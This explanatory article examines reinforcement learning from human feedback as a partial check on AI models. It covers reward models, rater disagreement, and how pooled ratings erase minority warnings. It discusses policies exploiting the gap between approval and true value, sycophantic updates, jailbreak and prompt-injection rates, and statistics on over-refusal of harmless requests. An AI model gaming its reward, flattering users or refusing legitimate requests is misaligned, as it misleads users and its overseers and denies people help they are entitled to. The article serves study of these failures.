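# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a partial check on AI models: what it catches and what it misses

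## How human feedback trains and checks a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained further to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact, because most people can still read two replies and pick the more tactful one.

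The modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train programs to play Atari video games (*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*). People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that showed better play. Five thousand choices took roughly five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Researchers soon applied the method to language models, and it became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had trained the model this way.

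RLHF requires people to look at a model's answers and mark down the bad ones, so a company that uses it has also, to some extent, inspected its model. How useful that inspection is depends on who looks at what, and at which stage.

### From a pretrained model to a reward model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a pretrained Llama model from Meta was asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and fragments of web-page metadata. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

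*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of that further training. It describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to work as raters, people who judge model outputs for training or evaluation, usually for pay and under written guidelines. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the pretrained model learned to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

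For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

Those pairs train the reward model to predict which output people would prefer. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) even when the model being trained had 175 billion, partly because larger reward models were unstable to train.

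A formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 1 point more than B. The reward model then predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores over many thousands of pairs to make these penalties small. Predicting a probability is appropriate because raters disagree, and any two of the InstructGPT raters agreed only about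 73% of the time.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so the scale has no natural zero, and a high score does not mean that an answer is acceptable. Raters pick the better answer in a pair even when both are bad. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the raters' own example answers averaged zero.

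### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In the last step the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule for producing outputs. The policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Across many prompts, the aim is to

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

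Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r(x, y) is the answer's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, produced by supervised fine-tuning, gives it. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model on this answer. Its average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number β sets how much drift lowers the score. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1, 0.46 points are subtracted from the answer's score.

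The policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model because the reward model learned from answers that the starting model tends to give, and its scores are less trustworthy elsewhere. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for the penalty, along with the need to stop the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer. If training optimises the score too hard, the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF had made the model worse at some reading and translation tests.

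The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

One extra point of score multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Losing a point divides it by the same factor, so a low score can make an answer extremely rare, but no finite score brings its probability to zero.

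Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges this solution so that β times the logarithm of the probability ratio serves as the score. Developers can then use the comparison formula to train the policy directly on the raters' preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### True value, approval and score

The whole pipeline relies on a score that stands in for an output's true value, which is how good the output really is. The score is the reward model's prediction of approval, or how good people will judge the output to be.

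Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the last train home leaves. One answer briskly gives 23:40 from platform 2 and wishes them a safe journey. Another gives 22:55, which is correct, and suggests checking the station's website. A rater with forty more items to review does not check the timetable and prefers the first answer because it sounds more certain. The rater has approved the answer with less true value, and a traveller who relies on it will miss the train. The reward model, trained on many pairs in which the precise and friendly answer won, gives its highest score to a third answer, which lists platform numbers for every train that evening, offers tips on where to sit and ends with two good wishes. Raters would find that answer tiresome, so in this case a high score does not reflect their approval.

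More careful engineering can narrow the second gap. In one test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from some of their raters and tested them on the rest, and the models predicted the new raters' choices about 70% of the time. The first gap would remain even if a reward model predicted every rater perfectly, and the traveller would still be sent to the 23:40. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model learns from human approval and not from any record of what was actually good, so a policy can gain from the difference between the two.

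Researchers have observed both gaps in real systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Among conversations that users rated, these received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred answers with more potential to have these effects.

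### Where feedback acts as a check

Raters make the first human check of the model's behaviour. For InstructGPT, they did more than rank answers. They also scored answers from 1 to 7 and recorded whether each one invented facts, gave harmful advice, contained violent content or failed to follow the instruction. For a while they also recorded whether an output was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how the customer would use the text. Raters see a prompt and an answer, but usually not what happens next. They also didn't write the prompt, so they may have to guess what the person who wrote it wanted.

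A reward model lets developers assess far more text than any team of contractors could read, though each score is a prediction of how human raters would have judged the text. In the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, the reward model alone scored answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Developers also use reward models to filter outputs, for example by generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the highest-scoring ones as training examples. Most of the comparisons used to train the InstructGPT reward model involved outputs from earlier, supervised versions of the policy, so raters had mostly judged predecessors of the model that customers received.

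After release, many products let users give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and companies collect these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar check shortly before a full launch, in which OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of ChatGPT users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users know what they wanted, while contractors have to guess. Companies can also train models on users' ratings, as OpenAI did for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

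### Training against a fault and watching for it

A monitor is any process that inspects a model's behaviour and can raise an alarm or block an output. Raters and reward models also inspect outputs during training, but developers use their ratings to change the language model. Once training ends, the developer releases the changed model, and ordinarily neither the raters nor the reward model checks the answers that customers get.

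Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100 answers about medicines, and RLHF reduces that a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. If the product then answers ten million such questions, a thousand people still receive dangerous advice, and the training process doesn't identify which answers are dangerous. A monitor examines each answer as it comes and may stop a bad one, though it doesn't change the model's tendencies. Lambert mentions filters of this sort, such as Llama Guard, which chat applications use to intercept prompts and responses. Monitors also miss some bad answers and sometimes block harmless ones.

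Whether an instrument counts as a monitor depends on how developers use it. A company could run its reward model on every live answer and hold back those that score below some threshold, which would make the reward model a monitor. But it would be a compromised monitor, because training has made the policy good at earning high scores from that same model, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality after training than before. A fault that the reward model failed to penalise in training is likely to get past it again in use. This is one reason to want a monitor based on something other than the same ratings. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey, arguing for several redundant safety measures around RLHF.

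### The mix of rewards in 2025 and 2026

In the original recipe, human comparisons supplied the whole reward, but they usually no longer do. Lambert, in the version of the textbook dated 29 November 2026, treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's answers, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went through a long stage of this training, and its final stage mixed checkable problems with reward models trained on general preferences.

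Language models now do much of the comparing that human raters used to do. A model reads two answers and picks one, often guided by a written principle. Developers use AI feedback partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. His textbook's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are consistent but biased. That bias is a drawback when feedback serves as a check, because collecting more comparisons averages out noise but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

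Written documents now guide the process as well. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out how each company wants its models to behave. Rubrics are narrower, each listing criteria for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria range from the easily settled (exactly five artefacts) to matters of taste (language that stimulates curiosity). A language model judges the answer against each criterion, and the results are combined into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards as a basis for reinforcement learning, and notes that they depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them.

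These sources of reward have not replaced human feedback, mainly because they do not cover the same tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check, whereas reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque. No program can check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. OpenAI's 2025 account of its training lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users, and explains that the relative weights of these rewards shape the resulting behaviour.

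It is harder to establish how much of the reward comes directly from people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its description of the training text, but preference data can come from people or from models. Sharma and colleagues, whose lead authors worked at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that post-training had moved well beyond human feedback alone and often drew on synthetic data generated from specifications or constitutions, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role".

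## What human feedback catches

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published experiments that compared language models trained with and without particular kinds of human feedback. These experiments are old for the field, but they remain the clearest evidence of what feedback does on its own, because later developers combined it with many other training methods.

### InstructGPT and GPT-3

OpenAI built InstructGPT by training GPT-3, a pretrained model, on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to compare the two models' answers to prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 model 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix to make it follow instructions better, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters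 to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Some of that gain came from the example answers that raters had written rather than their rankings. Comparing InstructGPT with the model after supervised fine-tuning alone separates the two effects, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time. A second group of raters, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 contractors.

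These preference rates are slightly circular as evidence, because the training aimed to raise approval. Counts of specific faults are more informative. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, GPT-3 invented information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Raters also found that InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit length limits more often.

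The results for toxic text were weaker. When a prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It did no better without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the model had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Violent content and the denigration of protected groups were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between the models.

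### Asking raters about harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic researchers collected feedback on harm separately from feedback on helpfulness. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary writing, questions or plans and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others did red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to provoke toxic language or get help with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

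The researchers trained some models on the helpfulness choices alone and others on both the helpfulness and harmlessness choices. Workers found the helpful-only models far easier to red-team. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper that used human feedback only for helpfulness, restates that the models trained on both kinds of feedback were significantly more harmless. Since the training method was the same, the difference is good evidence that the harmlessness choices made the models more harmless.

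A rating can be narrow. Bai and colleagues found that reward models that had learned mainly helpfulness or mainly harmlessness did much worse than chance when tested on the other quality. If a user asks for help planning a robbery, a reward model that has learned only helpfulness will tend to favour the reply with the more useful plan. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to handle both qualities, and larger ones did so more easily.

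Bai and colleagues also retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week and gave each new version to the crowdworkers. Unlike most of InstructGPT's raters, these workers were therefore judging something close to the current model. The models improved significantly, and workers came to prefer the assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about the 57% figure because nobody in the comparison was trying to make the model fail.

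### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

Crowdworkers can recognise a plan for a robbery but may be less good at judging a reply to someone who is becoming psychotic. In 2025 OpenAI brought in more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners to help with such cases, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the models' actual ones, and advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, checked its definitions with outside experts, and used the guides both to train the model and to measure it. On 3 October 2025 the updated model replaced the August version of GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default.

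OpenAI reported the effects in three ways for each topic.

| Topic | Weekly users affected (estimate) | Fall in substandard answers in live use, against August GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Compliant answers on hard test cases, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
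| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

In every million weekly users, about 700 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1,500 have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into more than one group.

The scores in the last column look the most impressive but need the most caution. An automated grader produced them using the same guides that had shaped the training. OpenAI also built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly and almost any different model would have looked better. The clinicians' ratings are more independent, though some members of the same network had helped with the training. The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses to compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. By their count, the new model still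 gave about half to three-fifths as many undesired answers as GPT-4o on these difficult conversations. Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the remaining faults.

The falls of 65 to 80% in live use matter most to users, but they are not due to training alone. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It says the fall for suicide and self-harm followed both the improved model and the additional safeguards.

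OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives results for other topics. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Between August and October, the share of answers without disallowed content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on prompts about an intent to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. It rose from 65.3% to 70.6% on threatening harassment, which was not a focus of the clinicians' work, and fell from 93.3% to 92.5% on extremism. On a test of about four thousand short factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The last two changes are small and may be noise, but they give no sign that careful feedback on distress made the model more truthful about anything else.

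### How often models give disallowed content

By September 2026, the rates of harmful responses to direct harmful requests were low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of such requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through Anthropic's developer interface, without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless and about 1 in 19 helped with the harm. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% were harmless and about 1 in 210 were not. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra monitoring it applies to live traffic.

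Some of the remaining failures were fairly mild. Asked for an injection dose of an illegal drug, the model refused to give one but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. The failure rates also come from requests that testers wrote to be harmful. Most people never send such requests, so the share of all answers that contain disallowed content is presumably far lower.

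Adversarial prompts are harder. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse. When OpenAI inserted a known jailbreak into harmful requests, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave disallowed content in 3.3% to 7.4% of cases, depending on the subject, and the October version in 1.9% to 4.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model improved in tests with both fixed sets of attacks and attackers that adapt over several turns. It also reports that resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

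Raters do not account for all of this. Anthropic pays crowdworkers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but it says post-training aims for behaviour that fits its written constitution, and it doesn't say how much each kind of feedback contributed. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to follow specific guidelines and policies. It attributes Astra's resistance to attack to robustness training, including practice against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. To test whether that resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker it had not used in training.

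The system prompt for Fable 5.1 cut harmful responses about elevenfold without any change to the model, so the 2026 rates measure the combined effect of training and instructions. The 2022 comparisons are better evidence about RLHF itself.

### Four conditions for catching a fault

In the cases where feedback worked, the fault showed in the output, the rater could recognise it and disliked it, and it occurred often enough to appear in the rated sample (the prompts and outputs that people judged). If any of these conditions is not met, feedback can do little to correct the fault.

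If a customer asks for an answer in two paragraphs or less and receives five, a rater can spot the error from the request and response on the screen. InstructGPT's improvement at keeping to explicit limits fits this pattern well. The rater can't see a bad consequence that arises a week after someone acts on an answer.

Raters sometimes need expertise to spot a fault, even a visible one. An invented detail in a summary is an easy case because the rater can check it against the original text. The clinicians dealt with a harder one. In an example OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. A warm reply that accepted the belief might look kind to an ordinary rater, but a psychiatrist would see that it reinforced a delusion. The reply OpenAI presented as an improvement acknowledged the person's fear, told them plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts,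 and suggested ways to calm down and people to contact.

Whether raters dislike a fault depends partly on what they have been asked to look for. The robbery plan is easy to see and recognise, but it counted against a reply in Anthropic's data because red-teamers were asked to pick the more harmful one. A rater who considers only helpfulness might reward it. InstructGPT had a smaller fault, which was hedging on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome and listed many possible factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so raters may have seen the hedging and given it higher marks.

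A fault has to appear often enough in the rated responses for a reward model to learn from it. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 33,000 messages, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, would contain about three of these, and perhaps none that received a bad answer. That is too few for a reward model to learn much from. To get enough examples to rate, OpenAI sought out difficult conversations, and Anthropic's red-teamers deliberately provoked bad behaviour.

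Raters do not have to see every form of a fault for their feedback to correct it. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model also became better at following instructions in French and answering questions about computer code. Other faults remained. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. It is hard to know in advance which faults feedback will correct beyond the examples raters see.

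### Over-refusal as a false alarm

Human feedback can also fail as a check by teaching a model to over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model that has learned to avoid the subject of poison may not answer a parent who needs to know which household cleaners are poisonous to a toddler.

Rating for harm alone naturally leads to over-refusal, since a refusal rarely contains anything harmful. Bai and colleagues warned that focusing too much on avoiding harm leads to "safe" responses that do not meet the person's needs. In their own data collection, red-teamers always picked the worse of two replies, so the conversations moved steadily towards bad behaviour. The researchers chose this design to explore such behaviour thoroughly, but conceded that it was probably not ideal for teaching the model to behave well.

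Feedback can also correct over-refusal, which meets all four conditions as long as raters see enough sensitive but harmless prompts. Raters can easily spot an unnecessary refusal, and they find it annoying. Recent models rarely refuse harmless prompts. In Anthropic's September 2026 test, Fable 5.1 refused none of them when it had no system prompt. On claude.ai, it refused 0.34%, and Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, refused 1.54%.

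The system prompt that made Fable 5.1 safer also made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Suppose the model received a million requests on sensitive subjects, 1% of them harmful. At Anthropic's test rates, without the system prompt it would help with about 530 harmful requests and refuse no harmless ones. With the prompt, it would help with about 50 harmful requests and refuse nearly 3,400 harmless ones, or about seven needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This trade-off may well be worthwhile when the harm is serious, but much less so for a mild lapse like the advice on safer injection.

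Developers can sometimes make a model safer and reduce needless refusals at the same time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or attach judgemental warnings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a mixed result. When the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

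Users can get many more refusals than these tests suggest, because developers add other safeguards to a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. Evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long practical work, and the testing company Vals AI reported that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Separate classifiers that Anthropic had added to block dangerous requests in those fields caused the refusals. Without these classifiers or a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's own test.

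## How ratings become a score, and what is lost

A rater who notices a fault helps to correct the model only if that judgement affects the reward model's scores. Much of the judgement is lost before then, because the training data usually record only which of two answers the rater chose, not how strongly the rater preferred it, why, or whether the rater knew something that most people don't.

### At the rater's screen

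OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, both in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers, with a rough pass mark of 75%. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. Choosing raters who agree with the researchers makes the data more consistent, but it may exclude people who would notice what the researchers miss.

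Raters marked each answer for quality and faults, then ranked all the answers together, with ties where two seemed equally good. The reward model was trained only on the rankings.

The raters' instructions put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders, and the reward model would learn only the ranking from the training stage.

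At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose workers for how well they wrote, not for agreement with anyone, and early in the project about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. The instructions asked workers to check facts and warned them about invented web addresses, but the researchers didn't expect much checking, and workers often preferred replies with links that did not work. Pay may have contributed. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn a fee per task, and Bai and colleagues say this encouraged quicker conversations. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that paying raters per example gives them a reason to cut corners.

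Anthropic's interface also let workers indicate how strongly they preferred one reply over another. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so preferring a smooth reply to a clumsy one could count as much as preferring a safe reply to a dangerous one.

Later projects collect more from each rater. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that the chip company Nvidia gathered from more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale and wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web but could not use language models. They could also mark both answers as invalid, but the researchers then removed that pair from the dataset.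 This makes sense for training a reward model, since neither answer deserves a high score, but a report that both answers are bad is about the most useful one a rater could give for checking the model's behaviour.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about whether AI agents reveal private information, pairs of raters agreed on the better response 78% of the time. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to distressed users agreed 71 to 77% of the time.

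With some assumptions, an agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of how often raters are right. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that two raters each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Setting this equal to 0.73 gives p = (1 + √0.46)/2, or about 0.84. Each rater would then be wrong about one time in six. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, in which both raters are usually wrong, and we can't rule it out from the agreement rate alone.

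The 84% estimate assumes that every pair is equally difficult. If raters all got the easiest 46% of pairs right and guessed on the rest, they would still agree on 73% of pairs but be right on only 73%. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs also gives an accuracy below 84%, so 84% is an upper limit.

It also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on one pair in ten all the raters make the same mistake, such as preferring the confident but wrong train time to the correct one, and so agree with each other. For overall agreement to be 73%, they must be right about 82% of the time on the remaining pairs, which puts their overall accuracy at about 73%. Shared mistakes raise agreement, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule them out.

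An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), offers a partial test of whether raters make independent mistakes. Single raters matched the researchers' choice between two summaries 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters matched it 77% of the time. If raters and researchers were each right 83% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would match 78% of the time. Voting therefore removed nearly as much error as it would have if the mistakes were independent. But the researchers may have had the same blind spots as the raters, and voting would not expose those.

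Some disagreement comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally found one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The sample is small, and participants could also call a pair "about the same", which lowers both figures. Even so, a slight preference seems to predict the same person's choice a few days later barely better than chance.

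### What pooling does to a minority view

Raters often disagree for reasons other than error, but the arithmetic so far treats all disagreement as error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* and found that raters clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people reasonably differed over which they wanted.

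When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a reward model trained on their ratings should give both answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored the two answers nearly as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, one leading reward model gave an average probability of 76% that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed.

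Researchers often remove disagreement before training starts. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, up to five people rated each answer, and the researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another. The vendor also removed raters who often disagreed with the rest. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues filtered the later dataset similarly and reported a kappa of 0.890.

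Discarding ratings that disagree with the rest removes careless ones, but it can also remove warnings. Suppose one rater in ten recognises that an answer is harmful. With five raters, there is a 41% chance that at least one objects. If the researchers keep only the three ratings that agree most, the objection remains only when at least three raters share it, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

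Minority views can also vanish when researchers keep every rating. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard reward learning on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can fit any set of scores.

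Suppose someone asks how to lose weight before a wedding. Answer A is an enthusiastic plan for a long fast, B is a moderate diet, and C is too vague to be useful. Nine out of ten raters rank them A, B, C. The tenth knows that a fast like this can trigger a relapse in people who have had an eating disorder, and ranks them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
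|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long fast) | – | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| B (moderate diet) | 10% | – | 100% | 0.55 |
| C (vague) | 10% | 0% | – | 0.05 |

If nine raters think response A is 1 point better than response B and a tenth thinks it is 50 points worse, A is 4.1 points worse on average. But the comparisons would look the same if the tenth rater had thought A only half a point worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average values from such comparisons, however many there are. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, and the students who need the money lose a great deal.

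Borda counting can also depart from majority rule by passing over an option that beats every other one head to head, as the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. If the raters above also compared eight more answers as poor as C, the moderate diet's score would rise to 0.91 and overtake the fast's, although nobody had changed their mind and 90% still preferred the fast to every other answer. Whether the warning has any effect therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the pool.

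Reinforcement learning then exaggerates differences in the scores. If raters compare only A and B, a 90% preference for A becomes a score gap of about 2.2 points. In the exact optimal policy, that gap multiplies the odds of A over B by 9 when β is 1, and by about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. At the lower β, the trained model would almost never suggest anything but the fast, even though a tenth of the raters objected to it.

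Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of values for each answer, so that a wide range indicates hidden disagreement. Developers can then score an answer by the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, which mix judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harm. Given a safe response and a response to a successful jailbreak, a standard reward model scored the jailbroken one higher 25% of the time. Scoring by the bottom of the range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

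### Could the rater's own state bias the ratings?

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working conditions may also affect what raters choose. They hypothesize that people under prolonged strain come to prefer replies that offer instant sympathy and unconditional validation, and that delay practical advice. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same distressing material might all shift in that direction, and collecting more of their ratings would not average the shift away.

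If a fraction f of ratings come from people in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating reply by δ, the pooled preference moves by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a validating reply that would otherwise win half its comparisons wins 53% of them, which adds about 0.12 to the score gap. With β at 0.1, that increase would multiply the reply's relative odds by about 3.3. Clustering makes such a shift hard to measure. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

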